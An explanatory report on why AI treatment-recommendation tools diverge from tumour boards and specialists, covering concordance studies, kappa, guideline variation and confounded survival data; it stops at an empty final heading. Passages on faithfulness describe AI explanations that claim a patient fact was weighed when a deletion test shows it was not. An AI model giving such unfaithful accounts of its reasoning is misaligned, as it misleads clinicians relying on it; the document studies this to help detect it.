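# Why AI treatment recommendations differ from specialist practice, and how the reasons can be shown to clinicians

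## What are AI clinical synthesis tools, and what does it mean for one to diverge from specialists?

A clinical synthesis tool is an AI system that combines a patient's details with medical knowledge or literature to answer a clinical question or propose a treatment. A widely used American example is OpenEvidence, a platform where clinicians type a question and get a short answer with references. According to the Miami Herald, its rivals include OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians and UpToDate, an established electronic reference for doctors that now has a chatbot.

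Such tools sometimes diverge from specialists, meaning that they propose a treatment the relevant specialists did not choose or would not have chosen. When this happens, the tool may be wrong, the specialists may be wrong, or both choices may be defensible.

### From question to answer

An invented case shows the steps. A surgeon has removed a colon tumour from a 74-year-old watchmaker, and the pathologist has found cancer in two nearby lymph nodes. The man also has diabetes, and his feet have been numb for years, a sign of nerve damage. His doctor wants to know which chemotherapy would best lower the chance of the cancer coming back, and types the age, the stage, the diabetes and the numb feet into a tool. The doctor doesn't think to mention the man's trade. (In some hospitals nobody types the details at all, because software pulls them out of the electronic record.)

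The tool may then use retrieval, in which software searches for documents relevant to the question, picks out passages from guidelines and journals, and gives them to the model with the patient's details before it answers. Many AI search tools, and possibly all of them, work this way, according to *Open Evidence*, a page on the University of British Columbia's wiki. The references that come back are usually real. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence returned to 150 standard prompts and could not confirm that any were invented. They did not check whether the references support the claims in the answers.

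Last, a language model writes the answer. It recommends that the watchmaker take the drugs capecitabine and oxaliplatin for three months, explains that the pair lowers the risk of relapse once cancer has reached the lymph nodes, and cites a guideline. That week the hospital's tumour board, a group of specialists from several fields who agree on cancer patients' treatment, chooses capecitabine alone for him because oxaliplatin damages nerves and his are already damaged. He has also told the oncologist that he would accept a somewhat higher risk of relapse to keep the feeling in his fingers.

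### Learning from text and learning from patients

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. During training, a program feeds it passages from an enormous collection of text and compares its probabilities with the word that actually followed. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that word. The error is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The program then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this across the whole collection. Further training on sample answers and people's ratings produces a model that responds to questions.

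If the training texts often name those two drugs after describing colon cancer in the lymph nodes, training adjusts the model's numbers until it tends to name them too. Nobody enters a rule about oxaliplatin. A model's trained-in knowledge is what it can produce this way, without looking anything up. It contains little or nothing from after the knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training text thins out or stops. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, point to two consequences: a model without retrieval may reproduce superseded guidance, meaning advice that a later guideline or regulatory decision has replaced or withdrawn, and a model trained mostly on American medical text may default to American conventions. In their tests, web search narrowed these gaps but did not close them.

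Other systems learn from what happened to past patients. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied one for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Doctors treating sepsis must repeatedly decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The developers trained the system on the records of 21,065 patients with probable sepsis. A neural network condenses each patient's age, other illnesses, measurements, medicines and earlier treatment, in four-hour blocks, into a form that places similar patients close together. For a new patient, the system finds the most similar past patients, estimates the risk of death in hospital under each of twelve treatment plans, and recommends the plan with the lowest estimated risk.

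For the watchmaker, a system of this kind would compare earlier colon cancer patients who resembled him and had received different drugs, then rank the treatments by estimated risk. The ranking would be based on the patients who happened to be in the database, so the system would have no article to cite, whereas the language model draws on what people have written. The same divergence can therefore have quite different origins in the two kinds of system, and a clinician who wants to trace it needs to know which kind produced it.

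### Who uses them, and for what

The largest study of how clinicians use AI synthesis tools appeared in *JAMA* in October 2026. A team led by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital analysed how 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period and that the clinicians sent about 270 million queries. Clinical decisions, especially about treatment and management, accounted for 51.9% of the queries. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9%.

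Many of the questions were outside the clinician's own field. Among surgeons, 70% of queries were about nonsurgical topics, according to a family physician's summary of the study, Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026). Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that the share of queries outside the clinician's field ranged from 35% to 88% across specialties and was highest in emergency medicine. An oncologist who reads the answer about the watchmaker may notice at once that something is off, but an emergency physician may have no way to tell that a specialist would choose differently.

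Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study describes only use. The researchers did not assess whether the answers were correct or what clinicians did with them. The accompanying editorial stressed this gap: "engagement is not evidence of patient benefit" (quoted in Common Sense Family Doctor).

O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, reports an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, of whom 81% used AI professionally. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care; 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. In *MedArena* (2026), a comparison of language models on clinicians' own queries, about a third of the questions were about treatment and guidelines. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, sampled from the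 more than one million questions OpenEvidence receives each day and found that drug treatment and toxicity was the most frequent theme. They sampled equally from each specialty, so their results don't reflect the overall mix of questions.

### Right by which standard?

Judging whether a recommendation is right or wrong requires a reference standard. Researchers use four: what specialists decided, what a guideline advises, how an expert panel rates the choice, and what happened to patients.

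The tool's answer for the watchmaker matches the guideline's usual first choice but not the tumour board's decision. A panel of outside oncologists might well side with the tool if they saw only what the doctor typed, which didn't mention his work or his fingers. His outcome won't settle whether the tool was right either, because if he takes capecitabine alone and stays well for five years, nobody can observe what the two drugs together would have done.

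The sepsis system shows the same thing. Sivaraman and colleagues first applied an outcome standard to 6,928 patients whose records were not used in training. They could not treat these patients again, so they reweighted the average to count patients more heavily if their doctors had done what the system would have advised. By this estimate, the system's choices led to better outcomes than the doctors' own, although the two agreed most of the time. The researchers then had a panel of five sepsis specialists rate every possible treatment in six difficult written cases. Always following the system's single recommendation would have produced a choice the panel rated optimal in 31.8% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for physicians working without AI.

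The two tests used different patients, which probably explains part of the reversal. Among the 6,928, the system's estimated advantage also disappeared in some of the more complex groups, such as patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems. Still, a developer or a critic could accurately report only the result that supported their view of the system.

None of the four standards is as solid as its name suggests. In the sepsis experiment, unaided physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case between them, so the specialist's decision depended heavily on which specialist was asked. A tumour board recommends one treatment per patient, but the patient may not get it. The review *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance* reports that between 64% and 96% of board recommendations are carried out. A study that scores a tool against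 the board's advice can therefore reach a different result from one that scores it against the treatment given, even for the same patients.

Guidelines differ by country and by year. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared the American and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians, and built 731 test cases from points where the two differ. An answer can be correct according to one edition and deviate from the other. Readers also interpret the same document differently. Feng and colleagues reproduce two AI answers about blood tests after weight-loss surgery that both cite the same American surgical society. One recommends testing every three months in the first year, and the other recommends every three to six months.

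Members of expert panels disagree with one another. In a survey that OpenEvidence ran, Feng and colleagues had 149 physicians compare pairs of AI answers to questions from their own specialties. When two physicians judged the same pair, their ratings were within one step of each other on a five-step scale about three-quarters of the time, which is a lenient test of agreement. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the five qualities they rated, including accuracy, and 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify.

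Patient outcomes are hard to interpret, even though they seem like the standard that should override the others. In *The adherence paradox*, a study of breast cancer survival, the patients who benefited most in the 2003–04 cohort were those whose treatment departed from the guidelines. The researchers suspect that multidisciplinary expert panels contributed to this. Their data did not include patients' preferences, and in such records the people who get unusual treatment may differ from the others in ways that affect survival.

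### Why specialists depart from guidelines

Guidelines are written for typical patients and are often revised only every few years. Bergamaschi and colleagues, whose method relies on guidance as a standard, accept that clinicians often have sound reasons to depart from it, such as several illnesses at once, the patient's wishes, or local constraints.

*Guideline adherence of tumor board recommendations in lung cancer* reports that a tumour board's recommendations followed the guidelines for 75.5% of 314 patients. For another 15.6%, the board recommended more than the guidelines did, mostly a clinical trial or a therapy the guidelines did not yet include. For the remaining 8.9%, it recommended less, usually because of the patient's general condition, other illnesses or intolerance of a therapy. *Evidence-based cancer care* reports that an Austrian hospital's board fully adhered to the guidelines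 for 78.2% of 579 patients with breast or colorectal cancer. Patient preference was one of the two leading reasons for departing from them. A tool that always followed the guidelines would therefore have diverged from these boards in more than a fifth of cases.

In *Ways to improve guideline adherence in the emergency department*, an interview study on head injuries, some emergency department doctors said that a patient's mix of symptoms made it hard to know which guideline applied, and that one guideline could contradict another for patients with several ailments.

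Some departures from guidelines are unwise, though. *Patient and physician related factors of adherence to evidence based guidelines*, a study of drug treatment for diabetes and heart disease, found that physicians deviated most often because they wrongly assumed that a drug was not indicated or necessary. The study concerned general practice rather than tumour boards, but it suggests that a departure should not be treated as expert judgement until the reason for it is known.

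### Drivers and explanations

A driver is anything that, if changed, would change the recommendation. It can be a patient fact, a retrieved source, the wording of the question or a learned pattern. The counterfactual test checks for a driver by changing one part of the input and seeing whether the recommendation changes. For example, the watchmaker's doctor could delete the mention of numb feet and ask again. If the tool still recommends the same two drugs, the numb feet did not drive its answer, even if the accompanying text discusses nerves.

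If that text said that the nerve damage "was taken into account" and that the benefits outweigh the risk, a reader would probably accept it, even though the deletion test would have shown it to be false. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) summarises Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement. Asking clinicians whether an explanation makes sense to them therefore measures plausibility, and a high score is not evidence of faithfulness.

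Disputes over a divergence tend to confuse three questions: why the tool gave its answer, whether the answer is right, and why the specialists chose something else. Experiments on the tool address only the first. Judging whether the answer is right requires a reference standard, and even a correct answer can come with an explanation that misstates how the tool reached it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several language models on 150 medical exam questions and found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than those of incorrect ones.

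Analysing the tool cannot reveal the specialists' reasons. The board decided against oxaliplatin for the watchmaker partly because of his hands, which the doctor never mentioned to the tool. To learn this, someone has to ask the board or read its notes, and the notes may be missing. The tumour board review cites 2025 work by Ernst and colleagues that linked 58.8% of the recommendations not carried out to a lack of documentation.

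## How often do AI recommendations differ from specialists' decisions, and is the difference an error?

When researchers give a language model a case that a tumour board has discussed, the model and the board usually choose the same treatment. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026) reviewed studies published up to March 2026 and found concordance, the share of cases in which the two agree, of 62% to 76% across several cancers. Results published since then range from about 35% to 80%, partly because researchers count agreement differently.

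### Four comparisons from 2026

Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, tested four models on 107 consecutive cases from one South Korean hospital's board, mostly cancers of the bile ducts and pancreas. They switched web search off, gave each model the summary that doctors had prepared before the meeting, and asked it to choose surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, surveillance or further evaluation. GPT-4o's first answer matched the board's decision in 72.9% of cases, GPT-5.2's in 68.2%, Gemini 3 Pro's in 67.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 48.6%.

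The researchers gave each model every case three more times, in fresh sessions. On average, GPT-4o's repeat answers differed from its first in 30.2% of cases and Gemini's in 12.8%. When the researchers used each model's most frequent answer and left out ties, Claude's concordance rose to 66.3% and Gemini, at 74.5%, overtook GPT-4o. So some of the divergences occurred because the models answered inconsistently, and a clinician who asks only once can't tell which ones.

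The choice of model made an even larger difference in *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (Palzer, Genchev and colleagues, 2026), which studied 100 newly diagnosed patients in Aachen, Germany. Half had bile duct cancer and half had hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, agreed with the tumor board in 80% of the bile duct cases and 66% of the hepatocellular ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed in 56% and 38%. Much of the gap arose because Claude often recommended more tests before choosing a treatment, which accounted for 19 of its 22 divergences on bile duct cancer. It is debatable whether this counts as disagreeing about treatment, since a doctor could order the test and then query the model again. The board met in 2022 and 2023, while the models dated from early 2026, so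 changes in standard treatment may explain some of the differences.

Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, compared both ChatGPT's and the tumour board's recommendations with German guidelines. They randomly selected 30 patients who had had surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer at a hospital in Brandenburg, Germany. A surgical oncologist worked out what the guidelines advised for each patient. The researchers loaded the guidelines into ChatGPT, ran each case three times and took the majority answer. ChatGPT and the board each fully followed the guidelines in 21 of the 30 cases.

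Only one of the four studies showed a tool's recommendations to a working tumor board. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, ran two models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, on an ordinary notebook computer in Mainz, Germany, which kept patient data inside the hospital. For each of 17 patients with head and neck cancer, the board made its decision before reading the models' recommendations. Gemma's first-choice treatment matched the board's in 6 cases and gpt-oss's in 7. The board changed its recommendation once. The ethics committee had allowed changes only where a model raised something the board had overlooked or misjudged, so the board could not switch to an alternative just because it was reasonable. Board members judged the advice potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings of gemma and 17% of their ratings of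 gpt-oss.

### Why raw agreement misleads

In the Korean study, the board chose chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients. A tool that always answered "chemotherapy" would therefore have agreed with the board in 72.0% of cases. Of the four models, only GPT-4o agreed with the board more often in its first answers, and only by one patient. By the board's standard, such a tool would have been wrong for all 25 patients the board sent to surgery.

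Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking into account how often each party picks each option:

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Here *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance. The tool that always answers "chemotherapy" agrees with the board exactly as often as expected by chance, so its kappa is 0.

In an invented example, 100 patients each need either chemotherapy or surgery. The board and the tool each choose chemotherapy for 72 patients, though not always the same ones. They agree on 70 patients, 57 for chemotherapy and 13 for surgery, so *A* is 0.70. If the tool had assigned the same number of each treatment at random, the probability that both chose chemotherapy for a given patient would be 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.518, and the probability that both chose surgery would be 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.078. That makes *C* about 0.597, and kappa is 0.103 / 0.403, or about 0.26.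 The tool achieved roughly a quarter of the agreement possible beyond chance. It chose surgery for only 13 of the 28 patients for whom the board did.

For the two larger studies, the table compares the score of the first answers with the score from always recommending the treatment that study's board chose most often.

| Study and cancer | Model | Agreement with board | Constant answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
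| Jo and colleagues, bile duct and pancreas | GPT-4o | 72.9% | 72.0% | 0.43 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 68.2% | 72.0% | 0.37 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 67.3% | 72.0% | 0.29 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6% | 72.0% | 0.12 |
| Palzer and colleagues, bile duct | GPT-5.4 | 80% | 56% | 0.69 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 56% | 0.43 |
| Palzer and colleagues, hepatocellular | GPT-5.4 | 66% | 20% | 0.60 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 20% | 0.31 |

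GPT-5.2 in Korea and GPT-5.4 on hepatocellular carcinoma have nearly the same raw agreement with specialists, but their kappas, which correct for agreement expected by chance, are 0.37 and 0.60. Chance matches were much rarer for hepatocellular carcinoma because the Aachen board spread its decisions over nine kinds of treatment and chose none of them for more than a fifth of patients.

Kappa can also be misleading, because it drops when almost every case gets the same label, even if two people hardly ever differ. In *AI-Generated Treatment Recommendations in Newly Diagnosed Lung Cancer* (Popescu, Jidveian-Popescu and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers scored 135 recommendations on a five-point scale. Their scores were within one point of each other 93.3% of the time, but their kappa was 0.26 because both gave high marks to nearly everything. With scores distributed that way, the highest possible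 kappa was 0.52.

The measured agreement also depends on how broad the categories are. Birsin, Jeral and colleagues (2025), in *Stage II colon cancer*, compared ChatGPT with a board on patients whose tumours had not reached the lymph nodes. Liu and colleagues report that the two agreed on 70.4% of 179 patients when the options were observation, one type of drug or a combination, and on 91.1% when the only question was whether to treat. Jo and colleagues classified each plan by its first treatment, so they counted a disagreement if a model advised chemotherapy followed by surgery and the board advised immediate surgery, although both plans included surgery.

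### What lies behind a disagreement

Differences between AI recommendations and specialists' decisions have come from mistakes by the tool, mistakes by the specialists, cases with more than one reasonable answer, and facts that one side didn't have.

The Mainz board found that the models had misread some of the information they received. One model mistook a diagnostic procedure, in which doctors had only taken tissue samples, for an operation that had left tumour behind. In other cases, the models ignored earlier radiotherapy. These are clearly tool errors, because the correct information was in the documents.

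The Mainz board changed only one decision, to correct an oversight by the specialists. A staging scan had shown a secondary finding that nobody had followed up, and the board added the missing examination after Gemma flagged it. A possible example of a more serious error comes from Bucharest, where Popescu and colleagues mixed the treatments that 27 lung cancer patients had actually received with recommendations from four models. Two reviewers, who did not know which were which, both flagged only one as potentially unsafe, and it was a treatment that a patient had actually received. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to treat specialists' decisions as correct by definition.

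Some cases have no single right answer. *Heterogeneity of treatment preferences in the absence of guideline recommendations* (Soff, Benz and colleagues, 2025) reports how 123 certified colorectal cancer centres in Germany, Austria and Switzerland answered the same written cases on behalf of their tumour boards. One case was a 68-year-old whose colon tumour had grown through the bowel's outer surface but had not reached the lymph nodes. For this patient, 33% of the centres would have given no chemotherapy, 28% a single drug and 39% a combination containing oxaliplatin. A tool that recommended the most common choice would still disagree with 61% of the boards, and two boards picked at random would agree only about a third of the time. The centres differed little where the guideline rested on strong evidence. A tool's measured agreement with specialists therefore depends heavily on how many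 cases in the sample have no single right answer.

Missing information is harder to spot because the AI's recommendation and the specialists' decision can both look sound. *Validation and implementation of a mobile app decision support system* (Ural, Elter and colleagues, 2023) compared a Cologne board's decisions on prostate cancer with those of a phone app that follows expert-written rules and uses no language model. For one man with a high level of PSA, a blood marker for the disease, the app recommended surgery or radiotherapy and the board chose active surveillance. An independent specialist confirmed that the guidelines supported the app's answer, and the researchers counted the case against the board. But the patient had asked not to have treatment, which was a good reason for the board's choice, and the app did not collect this information.

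Outcomes seldom show which kind of divergence a case is. In Aachen, ChatGPT advised against surgery or recommended more tests first for four patients with bile duct cancer whom the board sent to surgery. Surgeons completely removed the tumour in two of them, giving them a chance of cure, and both were alive when the researchers wrote. In the other two, the surgeons found during the operation that they could not remove the tumour, and both patients have since died. Nobody knew beforehand which patients surgery would help.

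### Where the tool and the board both leave the guideline

In the Brandenburg study, Krollmann and colleagues scored the tool and the board against the same guidelines. Both followed the guidelines in 17 cases and both departed from them in 5. Only the tool departed in 4 cases, and only the board did in another 4. If the tool's nine departures were independent of the board's nine, we would expect both to depart for about 2.7 patients, so 5 is a noticeable overlap. With 30 patients, it could be a coincidence.

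The researchers think that both ChatGPT and the board tended to depart from the guideline in cases that were difficult or that it left to judgement. Consistent with this, 6 of the 14 individual ChatGPT answers with major deviations concerned patients for whom the guideline allowed either further treatment or surveillance. Full agreement with the guideline was also lowest in bowel cancer, where the rules have more optional branches. Another possible explanation is that case notes with too little detail misled ChatGPT and also made the board's decisions look less justified than they were.

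The Korean results are consistent with this. All four models' first answers differed from the board's in 17 cases. None of these was among the 31 patients whose tumours surgeons judged anatomically impossible to remove, a group with fewer treatment options. Disagreement by all four models was more common when the board had recorded low confidence in its decision, though that group had only 7 cases and the estimate is very imprecise.

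When the tool and the board disagree on a question that divides specialists, the disagreement is weak evidence that the tool has malfunctioned. It is much stronger evidence when the guideline is clear and the board followed it. In Brandenburg, the tool deviated in a major way while the board fully followed the guideline in only 1 case in 30.

### What blinded experts decided

Some studies have outside experts judge the AI's and the board's recommendations without knowing their source, so the board's decision isn't assumed to be right. The results of these studies conflict.

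The tool did best in *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (2026), a study of 100 cases from Split, Croatia. Two lung oncologists from other hospitals gave GPT-5-Thinking an average of 4.90 out of 5 and the board 4.14 in the first 50 cases, and 4.79 against 4.34 in the next 50. But the model's score averaged separate marks for imaging, pathology and treatment, while the board received one overall grade. In the second group, the model's mark for treatment alone was 4.46, close to the board's grade. Before they conferred, the two oncologists had given the board the same grade in only 30.7% of cases. The recommendations were unlabelled, but the oncologists may still have recognised the source because boards write tersely. In Mainz, the board's recommendations had a median of 20 words and the models' had 105 and 256. Some of the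 model's advice was also dangerous, despite its high average scores. One answer in the Croatian study recommended the immunotherapy drug nivolumab for a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a blood clot, and did not discuss the risk to the blood vessels.

To control for style, Popescu and colleagues in Bucharest put every recommendation into the same seven fields. Their main reviewer gave the real treatments an average score of 4.52 and the four models' recommendations averages between 4.37 and 4.48, with no statistically significant difference. This reviewer was married to the study's corresponding author, but a second reviewer also found no significant difference. With 27 patients, the study could have missed a small or moderate difference.

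Tumour boards were rated higher than ChatGPT in two other studies. In *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, Asoglu, Kose and colleagues (2026) had two oncologists score 242 gynaecological cancer cases. The board averaged about 94 out of 100 and ChatGPT-5 about 90. The oncologists had taken no part in the board's discussions, but they worked at the same university and may have shared the board's habits. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT-4o) in Supporting Tumor Board Decisions*, which covered 102 patients, one rater scored the board's plan higher in 36 cases and the other in 34.

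All of these studies graded whole samples, including the cases where the tool and the board recommended the same thing. An average over such a sample can't show who was right when they differed. Some scoring schemes also don't separate disagreement with the board from error. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* uses one category, "discordant", for both answers that conflict with the board's decision and answers that are clinically inappropriate, so a recommendation that improved on the board's would be graded the same as one that endangered the patient.

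The closest thing to a count of disagreements comes from Ural and colleagues' study of the prostate cancer app. Reviewers compared the app's and the board's recommendations without knowing which was which, and an independent specialist then examined the mismatches. There were only 17 among 1,873 cases, partly because the researchers had excluded the most complex patients. In 9 of the 17, the app gave no recommendation because it did not cover that type of tumour. In 6 of the other 8, the specialist agreed with the board, which had noticed that several positive biopsies all came from a single lesion. The app had treated them as a sign of higher risk. In the remaining 2, the app's recommendation matched the guideline, while the board's reflected the patient's wishes.

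That ratio cannot be applied to language models, which differ from specialists far more often and for different reasons. None of the language model studies described here includes an equivalent count. To produce one, researchers would have to take only the cases where the model and the specialists differed, rewrite both recommendations in the same form and length, and ask specialists from other hospitals to judge them, with the option of answering that both are acceptable.

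## Why do AI tools weigh the same patient differently from specialists?

The largest comparison of what influences models' and doctors' treatment choices comes from liver cancer. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to choose a treatment for each of 13,614 people in a Korean registry who were diagnosed with hepatocellular carcinoma between 2008 and 2020, then compared each answer with the treatment the patient had received. GPT-4o matched it in 31.1% of cases, Gemini 2.0 in 32.7% and Claude 3.5 in 26.8%. These rates are all lower than those from the tumour board studies above.

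The researchers uploaded the patients' data as a spreadsheet, with a description of its columns and the American and European guidelines in force when each patient fell ill. They told the models to act as the attending physician, follow the guidelines and enter exactly one treatment per patient. Two liver specialists judged whether each recommended treatment belonged to the same category as the one the patient actually received.

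### What each side's choices depended on

The researchers fitted one decision tree to the doctors' choices and one to each model's to see which patient facts went with which choices. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the platelet count is below a certain number. Each tree here is a surrogate model, a simple imitation of a more complicated decision-maker.

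The fitting software picks each question so that the patients in each resulting group received treatments as similar as possible. It measures how mixed a group is with the Gini impurity:

*G* = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ²

Here *p*ₖ is the share of the group that received treatment *k*. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients had surgery and 50 had another treatment, so *G* is 0.50. A question about platelets divides them into two groups of 50, one with 40 surgical patients and the other with 10. In each group *G* is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. The drop from 0.50 to 0.32 counts toward the importance of platelet count. A fact's importance is the total of the drops from all questions about it in the tree.

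Cancer stage had the highest importance in all four trees. For the doctors, platelet count came next, followed by INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. Both are related to the liver, because liver scarring lowers the platelet count and the liver makes most of the proteins that clot blood. In the models' trees, the factors after stage were mainly tumour size, growth into the portal vein, and the number of tumours.

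These rankings show association, so a fact with high importance did not necessarily drive the doctors' decisions. The doctors may have responded to something the registry didn't record, such as a shrunken liver on a scan, for which a low platelet count is a stand-in. They may also have carefully considered where in the liver the tumour lay, which no tree could have shown because the registry had no data on it.

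### Where the choices differed

The registry used the Barcelona staging system, in which A is early, B intermediate and C advanced disease. (The paper's text puts 43.2% of patients in stage A, but the counts in its table give 29.9%, or 4,064 people.)

In early disease, GPT-4o's most common mismatch was recommending surgery for patients who had received chemoembolisation (843 cases), in which a doctor injects a chemotherapy drug into the artery feeding the tumour and blocks the artery. In another 839 cases, it recommended surgery for patients who had received radiofrequency ablation, which destroys the tumour with heat.

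Early-stage patients whose treatment didn't match GPT-4o's choice were older on average than those whose treatment did (63.5 against 60.1 years). They also had weaker livers, with less albumin, slower clotting and lower platelet counts (about 125,000 per microlitre against 153,000). Their doctors may have judged surgery too dangerous. That can't explain the mismatches in which the AI tool recommended ablation for early-stage patients who had had surgery, as Gemini did for 465 patients and Claude for 530. Surgery and ablation can both cure early liver cancer, so both choices may have been defensible in many of these cases.

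In advanced disease, all three models often recommended sorafenib, a cancer drug that acts throughout the body, for patients who had received something else. GPT-4o recommended it for 670 patients who had received only supportive care and for 511 who had received chemoembolisation. The figures were 939 and 810 for Gemini, and 988 and 816 for Claude. GPT-4o also recommended supportive care alone for 436 patients who had received chemoembolisation.

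The guidelines generally advise drug treatment at this stage. The doctors often treated the liver tumour directly instead, apparently when the liver was still working well and the cancer had not spread far. Among the patients with advanced cancer whose treatment differed from GPT-4o's choice, 23.7% had cancer outside the liver, compared with 62.4% of those whose treatment matched it.

At the intermediate stage, GPT-4o seems to have recommended chemoembolisation for nearly everyone. It matched the actual treatment for 2,079 patients at that stage, the same number as its total matches on conventional chemoembolisation across all stages. The most common mismatch in the whole registry was a recommendation of chemoembolisation for a patient who was treated with surgery. GPT-4o appears to have assigned a treatment to each stage, which is roughly what the instructions asked for. The study is therefore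 better evidence of how the models applied guidelines than of how they would weigh a patient without those instructions.

### Why agreement went with longer survival in one stage and shorter survival in another

The researchers also compared how long patients lived. The table gives hazard ratios, adjusted for the patient differences recorded in the registry. A hazard ratio of 0.74 means that, at any given time, patients whose treatment matched the model's choice were dying at 74% of the rate of the other patients.

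| Stage | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (early) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B (intermediate) | 1.01 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| C (advanced) | 1.65 | 1.59 | 1.48 |

No doctor saw the models' recommendations, and the way doctors select patients for treatment could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't prove that doctors should follow the recommendations in early disease and ignore them in advanced disease.

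Suppose a poster on the clinic wall recommended surgery for early disease and drugs or supportive care for advanced disease. Surgeons operate on early-stage patients who are strong enough, so the patients whose treatment agrees with the poster are the stronger ones, and they live longer. In advanced disease, doctors reserve more aggressive treatment for patients whose livers still work well, so the patients whose treatment agrees with the poster are the sicker ones, including those whom doctors thought too ill for any cancer treatment. Agreement with the poster would therefore be associated with longer survival in early disease and shorter survival in advanced disease, even though the poster's advice depends only on stage.

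Several of the study's results fit this explanation. GPT-4o's hazard ratio in advanced disease was 2.27 before adjustment, so adjusting for the recorded differences between patients removed a good part of the gap. The registry did not record frailty or the position of the tumour, and nobody can tell how much of the remaining gap would disappear if it had. Among patients given the same treatment, those whose treatment matched the model's choice did not consistently live longer than the average for that treatment. Yang and colleagues attribute the survival differences to differences between patients rather than to the quality of the models' advice. The pattern remained after reweighting and in an analysis limited to patients who had lived at least a year, but neither method can correct for information that was not recorded.

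The study has other limits. The models date from 2024 or shortly after, and the researchers queried them in March 2025. The study presented each patient as one row in a table of thousands, which clinicians rarely do. The published prompts do not rule out that a chatbot wrote a short program to sort the rows by rule. The models had to name one treatment, so their answers could not list two reasonable options or include a request for another test. They received no scans and no information about what patients wanted. The registry also recorded the treatment given rather than the one advised, so some mismatches may have occurred only because a patient refused the advised treatment.

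### Facts that never reached the tool

Some of the divergence in Korea arose because the doctors had facts that the models lacked, not because they weighed the same facts differently. Yang and colleagues list frailty, the patient's preferences, other illnesses, whether surgery was technically feasible and what the hospital could offer. GPT-4o recommended a liver transplant for 45 early-stage patients who received only supportive care. A transplant requires a donor organ, a surgical team and a patient who can survive the operation, and the spreadsheet could not show whether any of these requirements was met.

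The researchers gave the models one piece of local information: the drug lenvatinib was available in Korea from 2018, and the combination of atezolizumab and bevacizumab from 2020. Without it, a model could have recommended a drug that Korean doctors could not yet prescribe. Even with this information, GPT-4o's agreement with practice was lowest for lenvatinib, at 1.8%.

A tool can also lack the priorities that specialists use to choose between acceptable options. Vanderbilt University's *Large language model GPT-4 compared to endocrinologist responses on initial choice* (2025) used invented diabetes patients for whom there was no clear-cut first drug. The 31 endocrinologists chose metformin, a long-established diabetes drug, in 31% of cases, and GPT-4 chose it in 12%. When the researchers changed the prompt to encourage metformin, GPT-4 chose it in 25%, which closed about two-thirds of the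 gap. Particular patient facts also strongly affected GPT-4's choices. It chose metformin in only 2.9% of cases with impaired kidneys or a history of stomach and bowel trouble. GPT-4 is an old model, but a newer one's answers will also reflect the priorities from its training and its developer's instructions if the clinic doesn't state its own.

A clinician can supply a missing fact in seconds once they know which one is missing. Often they don't know, as with the watchmaker's trade, and even specialists may only realise that such a detail matters when they hear it.

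### A leaning towards more tests and referrals

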